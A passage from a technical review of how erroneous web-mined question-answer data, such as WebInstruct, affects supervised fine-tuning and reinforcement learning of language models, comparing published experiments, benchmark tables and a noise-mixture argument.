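Some of the largest gains may be overstated. For the main comparison, Yue and colleagues used published scores for the base models where they could find them. In an experiment later in the paper, the base Mistral model scored 47.4% on GSM8K and 15.7% on MATH, well above its scores in the main comparison. Measured from these higher scores, Mistral's gain would still be large for a dataset with so many doubtful answers, but it would be 21 points on each test instead of 32 on GSM8K and 25 on MATH.

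The later experiment trained Mistral on separate parts of WebInstruct. Pairs from education sites gave better results than forum pairs on four of five tests, including GSM8K, by 7 points. Mathematics pairs alone gave the best MATH score but lowered the score on ARC-C, the school science test, from 77.6% to 74.1%. Surprisingly, the best score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems (59.4%) came from pairs that were neither mathematics nor science. Yue and colleagues credit the variety of subjects in that group. Part of the gain may instead come from learning to write out an answer to a question, which a model can learn from pairs on almost any subject.

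Yue and colleagues also compared WebInstruct with about 2 million examples from public instruction datasets. Much of the public data came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and a large part of it consisted of reworked training problems from GSM8K and MATH. This gives the public data an advantage on those two tests, so the table below also shows averages for the other five.

| Training data | Mistral-7B, seven tests | Mistral-7B, other five | Mixtral-8×7B, seven tests | Mixtral-8×7B, other five |
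|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct | 52.8 | 52.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Public datasets | 53.4 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 59.9 |
| WebInstruct, then public datasets | 58.0 | 55.3 | 62.9 | 61.4 |

Without GSM8K and MATH, WebInstruct was better than the public data for Mistral but slightly worse for Mixtral. Combining the two gave the best result in every column, although those models also trained for longer. Models therefore seem to learn something from WebInstruct that they don't learn from the public datasets, but a much smaller collection can match or beat it.

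Llama-3-8B averaged 59.1 after training on WebInstruct and the public data, against 53.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the assistant model that Meta trained on 10 million human-annotated examples. Yue and colleagues call this an apples-to-apples comparison, but it is less clear than they suggest because the public data again included reworked problems from the two mathematics tests. With WebInstruct alone, Llama-3-8B averaged 54.3, less than a point above Meta's model.

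### Losses from a small sample

Wang and colleagues trained three base models on their sample of 50,000 pairs. Qwen2.5-7B is a general model, while DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on large amounts of mathematical text. Training took one pass through the data in batches of 512, so each model received only about 98 updates.

The researchers repeated the training with two other sets of the same size. One contained only pairs that GPT-4o had judged correct. The other kept the questions from the raw sample but replaced every answer with a new one from GPT-4o. The averages below cover six mathematics tests.

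| Model and test | Untrained | Raw pairs | Pairs judged correct | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, average | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 33.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 64.3 | 34.7 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 49.8 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 85.4 | 59.5 | 70.8 | 77.4 |
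| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 55.4 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 91.6 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 90.0 |

Small differences between these averages are weak evidence, because two of the six tests are competitions with only 30 and 40 questions, each counts for a sixth of the average, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Qwen2.5-7B's drop after fine-tuning on raw pairs is too large for this to matter, since its average on the other four tests fell from about 44 to 26.

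The choice of checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test. This favours the trained models on MATH, so it cannot explain why Qwen2.5-7B lost 19 points there. It could explain some of the loss on GSM8K, because the best checkpoint for competition problems may not be the best for grade-school ones.

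### Why wrong answers are not the whole explanation

Replacing the raw pairs with pairs judged correct raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 18 points, to slightly above that of the untrained model. Wrong answers may have caused nearly all the damage, but some of the gain could also come from differences between the questions in the two sets. GPT-4o passed only about 56% of the raw sample, or 28,000 pairs, so at least 22,000 of the verified pairs must have come from elsewhere in WebInstruct. Questions whose stored answers pass such a check are also likely to be easier and more clearly worded, and easier questions may be better or worse to learn from.

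The drops in GSM8K scores are harder to explain by wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B lost 25.9 points when fine-tuned on the raw pairs, and the verified pairs recovered only 11.3 of them. GPT-4o's answers recovered 17.9, which still left the model 8 points below its starting score. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the verified pairs recovered just 1.4 of the 14.2 points lost. GPT-4o certainly let some wrong answers through, but they could explain that result only if it missed nearly all the harmful ones. DeepSeek-Math-7B is the exception. The verified pairs more than made up for its loss, so wrong or otherwise poor pairs could account for all of it.

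Results on MATH also suggest that something besides correctness affected the scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 16 points higher when trained on the verified pairs than on GPT-4o's answers, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 11 points lower. If correctness alone explained the difference, both models should have done better with the same set.

#### Answer format

Part of the apparent loss may come from differences in prompting. Wang and colleagues' test prompt has instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, but no worked examples. Their scores for Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning are identical to those in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which used prompts with four worked examples, so they probably took the scores from that report. If so, the fine-tuned models were tested without the worked examples that the original model was given.

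The format of the training answers may also have lowered the scores. The prompt for GPT-4o's replacement answers required them to end with the word "Answer" and a colon, followed by the result. A model that copies this ending may ignore the instruction to use a box. Fan and colleagues warn that many science evaluations accept only boxed answers, so they wrote rules to recognise other endings too. Wang and colleagues don't report how many responses their grading program failed to read. Counting those responses, or rerunning the evaluation with a grader that accepts other endings, would show how much of the loss came from format alone.

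The short training makes this explanation more plausible. A model seems unlikely to forget grade-school arithmetic in 98 small updates, but it could well learn a new way of presenting its answers.

#### Missing steps

A change in presentation can also cause a model to make mistakes if the new style leaves out steps. Mahdavi and colleagues mined a forum for competition mathematics and found that training on the original solutions "significantly degrades" a model's test scores. These solutions were often correct but brief, because posters leave out steps that other contestants already know.

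For example, one post asks for all natural numbers x and y such that 2^(2^x) + 1 = 17y. The reply shows that x can be at most 2 and immediately gives the only solution, x = 2 and y = 1. Qwen2.5-72B rewrote the solution to check each remaining value as well. x = 0 gives 3 and x = 1 gives 5, neither of which is divisible by 17, while x = 2 gives 17. The original proof is fine for an experienced reader, but a model that imitates it gets no practice in checking cases.

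Mahdavi and colleagues tested an early version of their dataset and found that rewriting the solutions step by step raised accuracy on every benchmark. The rewriter may also have corrected some mistakes, so the brevity of the original solutions may not explain the whole gain. WebInstruct's refiners also added steps, but they left gaps, such as the missing arithmetic in the distance problem. A model that learned to skip arithmetic would have to guess sums in GSM8K that it could previously work out.

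#### What the base model already knew

Some base models may have had little to learn from WebInstruct. To build the pretraining data described in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched Common Crawl for mathematical pages with a fastText classifier, then had Qwen2-72B-Instruct extract and refine question-answer pairs from them and write new ones. They cite *MAmmoTH2* as an inspiration. The final collection, which also included ordinary web pages, books and code, held more than a trillion tokens. Qwen2.5-Math had therefore already been trained on mined pairs refined by a newer model, and another 50,000 refined by an older one could change its style without adding much knowledge.

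This would also explain why datasets not mined by this pipeline lowered the model's GSM8K score. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 50,000 examples from each of several other sources. With MetaMathQA, in which GPT-3.5 rephrased and answered problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, the score fell from 91.6% to 79.5%. That is only 2 points higher than with raw WebInstruct pairs, even though MetaMathQA is partly based on GSM8K. The score was 88.3% with NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems, and 90.2% with AceMath, another mathematics dataset.

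The averages over all six tests differed much more. MetaMathQA left the model at 37.5, almost exactly where it started, while NuminaMath raised it to 47.3 and AceMath to 49.7. So 50,000 examples can improve this model considerably if their solutions are good. Raw WebInstruct pairs gave the lowest average of any set in the paper, though only 2.4 points below a well-known synthetic dataset.

### More pairs, but little progress on MATH

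A larger sample should help if the only problem with the 50,000 pairs was that there were too few. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on increasing amounts of WebInstruct, their own NaturalReasoning, and OpenMathInstruct-2, a dataset of model-written math problems. They made three passes through each set and averaged the scores of the last three checkpoints. One of their tests was MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

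| Training data and test | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct, MATH | 9.6 | 11.7 | 14.5 |
| WebInstruct, GPQA | 29.0 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| WebInstruct, MMLU-Pro | 29.4 | 35.2 | 37.5 |
| NaturalReasoning, MATH | 45.2 | 52.5 | 55.6 |
| NaturalReasoning, GPQA | 26.6 | 31.8 | 30.1 |
| NaturalReasoning, MMLU-Pro | 43.5 | 45.4 | 46.7 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, MATH | 50.8 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
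| OpenMathInstruct-2, GPQA | 25.6 | 27.2 | 26.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.0 |

WebInstruct's results improved with size on two of the three tests. The 3-point drop on GPQA is weak evidence for the diminishing returns that Yuan and colleagues infer from it. GPQA has only a few hundred questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%, and a drop that small could easily be chance. The 8-point gain on MMLU-Pro, a much larger test, is more reliable.

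The MATH scores are surprisingly low. Llama-3-8B, a slightly older model, scored 21.3% in Yue and colleagues' tests before training on WebInstruct and 35.8% after training on the full dataset. The extra pairs may account for some of the gap, but the prompts also differed. Yuan and colleagues gave no worked examples, so a model had to rely on the answer format it had learned in training. WebInstruct's answers end in many different ways, so a grading program could have missed some correct ones. If so, 14.5% may understate the mathematical ability of a model trained on WebInstruct, although someone using it without examples would still get answers in inconsistent formats.

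Yuan and colleagues conclude that difficult and varied questions make training more efficient. Their experiment can't separate this effect from that of answer quality. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the responses in NaturalReasoning, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct wrote those in OpenMathInstruct-2, where a majority vote among several solutions selected the final answer. WebInstruct's responses came from older and weaker models working from web text. Testing the questions alone would require having the same model answer all three sets.

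### Do mined pairs help weak models and harm strong ones?

Wang and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the strength of the base model. They say fine-tuning brings large gains to weaker models such as Mistral, but can harm a model already trained extensively in reasoning unless the data is carefully checked. The shrinking gains in Yue and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that stronger models have less left to learn.

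Wang and colleagues' own results fit this less well. DeepSeek-Math-7B had by far the lowest average score of their three models, yet its GSM8K score almost halved after training on raw pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the highest average and lost the least, and its MATH score rose by 3.6 points.

The two papers also report different results for models of similar strength. On Yue and colleagues' seven tests, DeepSeek-Math-7B averages 48.0 before training on mined pairs, which puts it between Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, both of which improved with WebInstruct. Yi-34B started slightly higher than DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K, but it gained 8 points there while DeepSeek-Math lost 30, so strength can't explain the difference. The amount of training is a more likely explanation, because Yue and colleagues' models processed 400 times as many pairs, counting repeats. A small sample might disturb a model's style before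 teaching it anything useful, and a larger one might then make up the loss. The different prompts could also explain the results.

Other mined datasets have helped models that were already good at mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues took four models that had already been through instruction tuning or specialised mathematical training and fine-tuned them on 647,000 rewritten forum pairs whose answers nobody had checked. Mathstral-7B, which started at 56.3% on MATH, higher than Qwen2.5-7B, rose to 60.8%. The other three gained between 6 and 12 points. All four also improved on two sets of olympiad problems. Since Qwen2.5-72B wrote the solutions, the smaller models may have learned as much from that model as from the forum.

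Fan and colleagues found that stronger models benefited more, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. They trained base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 series on *MegaScience* and compared each with the official assistant version of the same model. In the Qwen2.5 series, the model trained on *MegaScience* averaged 3.0 points below the official version at 1.5 billion parameters, about the same at 3 billion, and 2.2 points above it at 7 billion. In the Qwen3 series, the *MegaScience* models' lead grew from 1.0 point at 1.7 billion parameters to 3.2 at 30 billion, apart from a dip to 0.4 at 4 billion. Fan and colleagues suggest that small models can't yet learn from university-level problems.

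This is a demanding comparison, because the official versions had much more elaborate training. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the Qwen2.5 versions were trained on more than a million supervised examples and then went through two stages of learning from preferences and rewards. But only about half of *MegaScience* consists of pairs mined from textbooks. The rest consists of questions from NaturalReasoning and another dataset, with new answers from DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tuned on the textbook pairs alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.3, just below the official version's 58.8. Fan and colleagues also switched off the official Qwen3 models' long reasoning mode, so the results don't show that mined pairs would improve a current model that reasons at length before answering.

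The textbook pairs were also cleaner than WebInstruct's. Besides giving their refiner the source text, Fan and colleagues filtered out pairs with contradictory reasoning or missing information. Refining with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead of DeepSeek-V3 lowered the trained model's average from 57.3 to 55.5. (The paper prints 58.3 for DeepSeek-V3, but its averages for the separate subject groups work out to 57.3.) These results support a narrower version of Wang and colleagues' explanation, that a strong model can gain from mined pairs if their answers are at least as good as those it would write itself. Testing this would require training weak and strong models on the same pairs, in both small and large amounts, and giving them all the same prompts.

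### Following instructions and holding a conversation

Fine-tuning on raw pairs can make a model better at responding to requests but worse at mathematics. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores conversations out of ten, and on IFEval, in which a program checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit.

| Training data | MT-Bench | IFEval, strict | Mathematics average |
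|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.79 | 26.6% | 37.8 |
| Raw pairs | 5.23 | 31.5% | 35.1 |
| Pairs judged correct | 5.41 | 32.8% | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's answers | 5.38 | 32.5% | 50.4 |

Training on the raw pairs brought most of the improvement that training on the better data did. A pair can teach a base model to answer a request and stop, even if the answer is wrong. Training on GPT-4o's answers improved mathematical performance far more than training on the verified pairs, but it did no better on either of these tests. A developer who compared the three datasets only on conversation would therefore see little reason to check the answers.

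Yue and colleagues also report results on chat benchmarks, but only for models that were later trained on the public datasets as well. On MT-Bench, their version of Mistral-7B scored 7.88, against 7.60 for the official assistant version. Their version of Llama-3-8B scored 7.95, against 8.02 for the official one. Because the public datasets included chat data, these scores don't show how much WebInstruct contributed.

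## How much wrong data can supervised fine-tuning absorb?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can absorb a fair amount of wrong data when the errors are scattered, because right answers to similar questions outweigh each error. Errors that follow a pattern do much more harm. When researchers have added errors on purpose, the results have ranged from no measurable loss to near-total failure. The kind of error explains much of this range, but the number of solutions per question and the way researchers measured success also contribute.

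### What a model learns from a mixture

SFT minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a stored answer. Suppose a model sees the same question many times, and a share e of the stored answers is wrong. These answers then follow the distribution

q = (1 − e) c + e w,

where c is the distribution of the correct answers and w that of the wrong ones. The average loss is

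−Σ q log p = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q), the entropy of the stored answers, doesn't depend on the model. KL(q‖p) measures how far the model's distribution p is from the stored answers' distribution q, and is zero only when the two are equal. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving wrong answers as often as they occur in the data.

GPT-4o estimated WebInstruct's error rate, e, at 0.44. If the errors are spread evenly over 11 different wrong answers, each has a probability of 4%, against 56% for the right one. A model that learned these probabilities would be right every time if it always gave its most likely answer, but wrong 44% of the time if it sampled from them.

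If all the errors agree, the wrong answer has a 44% share and the right one still wins narrowly, with 56%. However, the noise rate (the share of wrong pairs) can vary between questions. An average of 44% could mean 80% on three-tenths of the questions and about 29% on the rest. Where the rate is 80%, the right answer has a 20% share, so a wrong answer wins if it makes up more than a quarter of the errors. A right answer can also lose if it appears in several forms. If half the correct answers to the distance problem read 61√(2/905) and half read 2.87, each form has 28%, and a single wrong answer with 44% beats both.

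WebInstruct differs from this ideal case because it has only about two wordings of each question, usually with the same stored answer. The argument applies to such data only if errors generalise across similar questions. An arithmetic slip in one exercise has little effect on how a model answers the next. But if many stored answers contain the error that aggregate demand falls in wartime, a model may repeat it for wars that appear in none of them.

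A base model also has knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning may stop before the model has fitted every error. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, cite earlier evidence that neural networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they memorise individual errors.

When solutions have many steps, the noise rate depends on whether one counts wrong solutions or wrong steps. If each step has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 33% of 20-step solutions contain an error (1 − 0.98²⁰). Under the same assumption, if 44% of 20-step solutions contained an error, only about 2.9% of their steps would be wrong. Since SFT trains on every token, most of what a model imitates in a "wrong" solution may be correct mathematics.

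The effect of an error also depends on whether it spreads to later steps. A wrong number in the second step changes every later result, even if the reasoning after it is correct. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, in which models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but were highly sensitive to mistakes that corrupted all the following steps.

### Errors in answers and errors in questions

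Errors in the question usually do less harm than errors in the answer, because SFT normally trains a model to reproduce only the answer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the two on three tasks: classifying restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. In one condition, the researchers flipped the label or swapped the answer for a randomly chosen one. In the others, they left the answers alone and put typing errors into about 10% of the input words, or grammatical errors into about 15%. The table shows scores after training with 40% of the examples corrupted.

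| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong answers | Typing errors in input | Grammar errors in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy), GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Passages (word overlap), GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Passages, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Passages, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
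| Translation (BLEU), GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers lowered every score, while errors in the input rarely made much difference. Individual scores aren't very reliable, though. On passages, Llama-2-7B scored 52.2 with 30% wrong answers and 73.9 with 40%, a rise that the additional wrong answers alone can't explain.

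The mixture argument explains part of the pattern. A review has only two possible labels, so all the errors on similar reviews give the same wrong label. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the right label is only slightly more common, and an imperfectly trained model can easily miss the difference. Randomly chosen French sentences almost never match one another, and the two models that could translate lost only about two points.

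The losses on passages are harder to explain, because those wrong answers were random too. One possible reason is that a model writes its answer one token at a time, and even random wrong answers often start with the same token, such as "the".

Damaged instructions sometimes help. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on about 123,000 examples. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in up to 100% of the instructions but left the responses unchanged. On undamaged test questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training with every instruction damaged, and 78.1% after training on the original data. On GSM8K, it scored slightly lower with the damaged instructions, at 82.0% against 82.3%.

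These differences are small, and the best level of damage varied by model. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise makes a model rely less on particular phrasings. They also changed only the instruction, such as "Rewrite the given paragraph", and left the paragraph itself intact, so a model could often infer the task from the rest of the example.

Damage to mined questions can be more serious. If a question loses an exponent, its stored answer can become wrong, which affects training in the same way as an error in the answer itself.

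### Mismatched answers and consistent falsehoods

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, compared scattered errors with errors that follow a rule. They fine-tuned models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 11,265 general instructions, from which they had removed most of the mathematics. In one version, they paired each affected question with the answer to another, as happens when extraction attaches an answer to the wrong exercise. In another, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write answers that had the expected form but contradicted the request or the facts. They corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples.

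As the share of mismatched answers in the training data rose, accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero, and the models gave consistently irrelevant answers only when all the training answers were mismatched. They learned to contradict the correct answer at a much lower share, and many did so often when only a quarter of the training pairs were contradictory. Accuracy fell to roughly 25% when the share of contradictory pairs was high. A model can apply the rule "state the opposite" to any question, whereas an irrelevant answer to one question has no bearing on the next.

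Larger models learned this rule better, which Scaria and colleagues call a "capability curse". Phi-4 Mini, the most accurate model before training, lost the most accuracy. Its drop alone would be weak evidence because it also had the most accuracy to lose, but in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, too, larger models followed the false pattern more closely than smaller ones. In the 2026 noise study, by contrast, the largest model was usually the least affected by flipped reviews and mismatched translations. Larger models may therefore be less affected by scattered errors but more likely to learn consistent ones.

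The mixture argument predicts that a model trained with 25% contradictory answers will give contradictory answers about a quarter of the time, but many models did so more often. When the team spelled a quarter of the training answers backwards, accuracy fell almost to zero, and a judge model classified nearly all responses as following the reversed pattern. The accuracy score may exaggerate the damage, because the team reversed the responses before grading them, which would have turned any normal answer into nonsense. The result still suggests that corrupted text can do more harm than its share of the data implies.

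### When a fifth of the solutions made no difference

*OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known result suggesting that fine-tuning can tolerate wrong data. The team had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct write many solutions to problems from the MATH training set, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. They then made 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the data wrong, either by using solutions with incorrect final answers or by pairing correct solutions with unrelated questions. They averaged each result over four runs.

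With at least 256,000 pairs, accuracy hardly fell when up to 20% of the solutions were wrong. It also fell little even when 40% of the solutions were correct but mismatched.

Removing suspect solutions didn't help either. Judge and reward models flagged 6–12% of 128,000 solutions for reaching a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Accuracy was 43.6% without filtering and 43.0–43.8% with it. Only about 60% of a sample of 20 flagged solutions were wrong, so the filters also removed good ones.

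Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that extensive filtering has limited value for SFT, but their data was close to the ideal case of the mixture argument. The 256,000 pairs covered about 6,500 questions, which is around 39 solutions per question. At a noise rate of 20%, a typical question would have about 31 right solutions and 8 wrong ones. The balance was probably worse on hard questions, where the model writing the solutions failed more often. In WebInstruct, by contrast, a question with a wrong answer may have no correct one.

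Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model either on its own solutions or on the same number of solutions per question from the 405-billion-parameter model. Every solution reached the right answer, but the trained model's accuracy was 30.1% with its own solutions and 37.9% with the larger model's. A preliminary analysis suggested that the smaller model more often reached right answers by wrong reasoning. If so, errors in the steps can matter a good deal even when every final answer is correct.

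### Does structure matter more than correctness?

Some researchers argue that SFT mainly teaches a model how to organise its reasoning, so the facts and figures in the training solutions matter less. To support this view, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, used 4,618 long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that checks and revises its work as it goes. They damaged the solutions in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The averages below cover four mathematics tests.

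| Training solutions | Average |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| Unrelated steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

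Training on wrong final answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, and most of the drop came from AIME 2024, where the model solved three fewer of the 30 problems. The drop could easily be due to chance. Shuffling or deleting all the reasoning steps removed the whole benefit of training.

The wider claim that content has little effect is less secure. Replacing 70% of the digits did about as much harm as shuffling a third of the steps, and replacing all of them did far more harm than any damage to the structure. The model could tolerate many scattered errors, but it still needed some correct content. The mixture argument suggests why. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. When all are replaced, every digit is equally likely, so the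 correct one no longer stands out.

A larger experiment, using solutions with wrong final answers, gave similar results. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They then trained models from the Qwen and Llama families on either the 22,222 correct attempts or the 25,778 incorrect ones. In mathematics, models trained only on incorrect attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and improved 94.7% as much over the original models. On tests of science, coding and general knowledge, the two groups were usually within about a point of each other.

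The models didn't simply memorise the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the training problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on incorrect attempts, nearly as much as after training on correct ones (36.4%). Wrong attempts were most useful when correct ones were scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% after training on 512 correct attempts, and adding five wrong attempts for each correct one raised this to 26.4%. The larger set also meant more training, so the gain doesn't show that wrong attempts are as useful as additional correct ones.

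#### Wrong final answers and wrong reasoning

A solution with a wrong final answer may contain only a small slip. Chandra and colleagues read ten such solutions from each of two models and found only minor problems in six from one model and seven from the other. Among solutions with correct answers, four out of ten from one model and two out of ten from the other had fundamental flaws.

One of these concerned a student choosing four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, who must take English and at least one mathematics course. The model found the three programmes containing both mathematics courses, then counted the same three again under "algebra and another math course" and again under "geometry and another math course". Its total of nine is correct only by luck, because the six repeats happen to equal the number of programmes it missed, which have one mathematics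 course and two of history, art and Latin.

To test the effect of reasoning that was bad throughout, Chandra and colleagues prompted a model to write completely flawed solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that had correct answers and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result. Its best score on 500 MATH problems fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter of the data was flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when all of it was. Training on ordinary solutions with wrong answers gave 19%, close to the score with a quarter of the data completely flawed.

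The team describes the result at 25% as tolerance because it roughly matches the score from training on correct solutions written by people (17%). But it is more than a fifth lower than the score from training on clean solutions from the same model. The human solutions may have done poorly because of their style. When a model paraphrased them, the score rose from 17% to 20%, and the larger Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 30% to 37%. Some of the benefit of refining web-mined pairs could likewise come from wording that suits the model being trained.

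Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Three models scored 34–38% after training on correct solutions and 16–21% after training on wrong ones. A Countdown solution that misses the target fails the task's only requirement, while a long proof with a small error still contains much worth imitating.

#### Errors that carry through a solution

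In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) planted errors in GSM8K solutions and carried each one through the later calculations. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 versions of the data and counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted, but reinforcement learning afterwards restored it.

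An error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last. Inserting a random number caused a slower decline than the other five types of error, which included swapping multiplication for division and leaving out a step. This fits the mixture argument, because a model can learn to swap one operation for another, but random numbers rarely agree.

The most damaging combination was correct working followed by a wrong final answer, and the least damaging was wrong working followed by the right answer. The scoring was based only on final answers, which partly explains this order. But the order also suggests that a model can learn to give answers that don't follow from its working.

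These results seem to contradict those of Yu and colleagues, whose models lost almost nothing when every final answer was wrong. GSM8K solutions are short, so one planted error spoils much of the text, and Misra and colleagues used a single type of error throughout each corrupted set. The attempts by Qwen3-4B were longer, and their errors varied. The two teams also used different models, so we can't tell from their results how much each difference mattered.

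### What filtering removes, and what accuracy misses

Removing wrong solutions can make the trained model worse. Models fail most often on hard problems, so keeping only correct solutions tilts the data towards easy ones. This may be why *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) found that models trained on unfiltered solutions did better than those trained only on solutions with correct final answers. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found that wrong solutions hurt on easy tasks, helped on hard ones, and made no significant difference on balanced subsets of the data.

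Nearly all of these experiments measured final answers, which can improve while explanations get worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked models' medical reasoning step by step after they had trained on reasoning written by other models. The trained models' answers improved, but their explanations contained more errors, even when the final answer was right both before and after training. A developer who needs only a diagnosis might accept that, but the errors may mislead a doctor who reads the explanations, and another model may later train on those explanations.

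Scores also depend on how a model produces its answers. If it always gives the most likely answer, the effects of scattered errors in its training data can stay hidden. Chandra and colleagues tested their models this way and reported the best score reached during training, and both choices make noise look less harmful. The same model may make more mistakes when its answers are sampled randomly.

### How planted errors differ from those in mined pairs

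Researchers usually spread planted errors evenly over a dataset, but errors in mined pairs probably cluster. A converter that drops exponents written in a certain format will drop them from every page that uses that format, and a quiz site with a faulty answer key may supply hundreds of pairs. Errors that share a source are more likely to be consistent with one another than random replacements are. A mined dataset with an average noise rate of 20% could therefore do more harm than the same rate did in *OpenMathInstruct-2*.

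Refinement adds a kind of error that most of these experiments don't reproduce. A refiner given a wrong answer may write sensible steps but still end with that answer, the combination that did the most damage in the GSM8K experiment. It may also write faulty steps that lead to the wrong answer, as in the quiz question about biased language.

The wrong solutions that proved useful came from capable models that had worked through the whole problem, so a student model could learn how to break a problem down even when the result was wrong. Many mined pairs lack this reasoning. A bare answer from a quiz page has no steps to learn from, so if the answer is wrong, the entire response is wrong. Mined pairs also often have several faults at once, such as a missing condition, skipped arithmetic and an inconsistent format, while most experiments add one fault to otherwise clean data.

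A direct test would keep WebInstruct's questions and style fixed, have experts correct only the wrong answers and steps, and train the same model on the original and corrected versions. The comparison by Wang and colleagues came close, but their verified pairs also had different questions.

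## Do wrong reference answers harm reinforcement learning?

Wrong reference answers harm reinforcement learning, mainly when the model tends to make the same mistake. If none of the model's attempts match the reference answer, it learns nothing from the question, which wastes computation but doesn't push it towards an error. Researchers disagree about how much harm wrong answers do, partly because they have studied different kinds.

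Because RLVR uses the stored answer only for grading, missing or false explanations in the data do no direct harm. But the grade then depends on a short stored answer, often a single number or letter.

### How a wrong key changes the training signal

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each question. A grader gives attempt i a reward r_i of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then calculates the attempt's advantage:

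A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the distance problem. Five give the right answer, 2.87, and three give 1.22 because the model misreads −7/2 as +7/2. With the correct key, the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. The table shows the advantages with this key and with two wrong ones.

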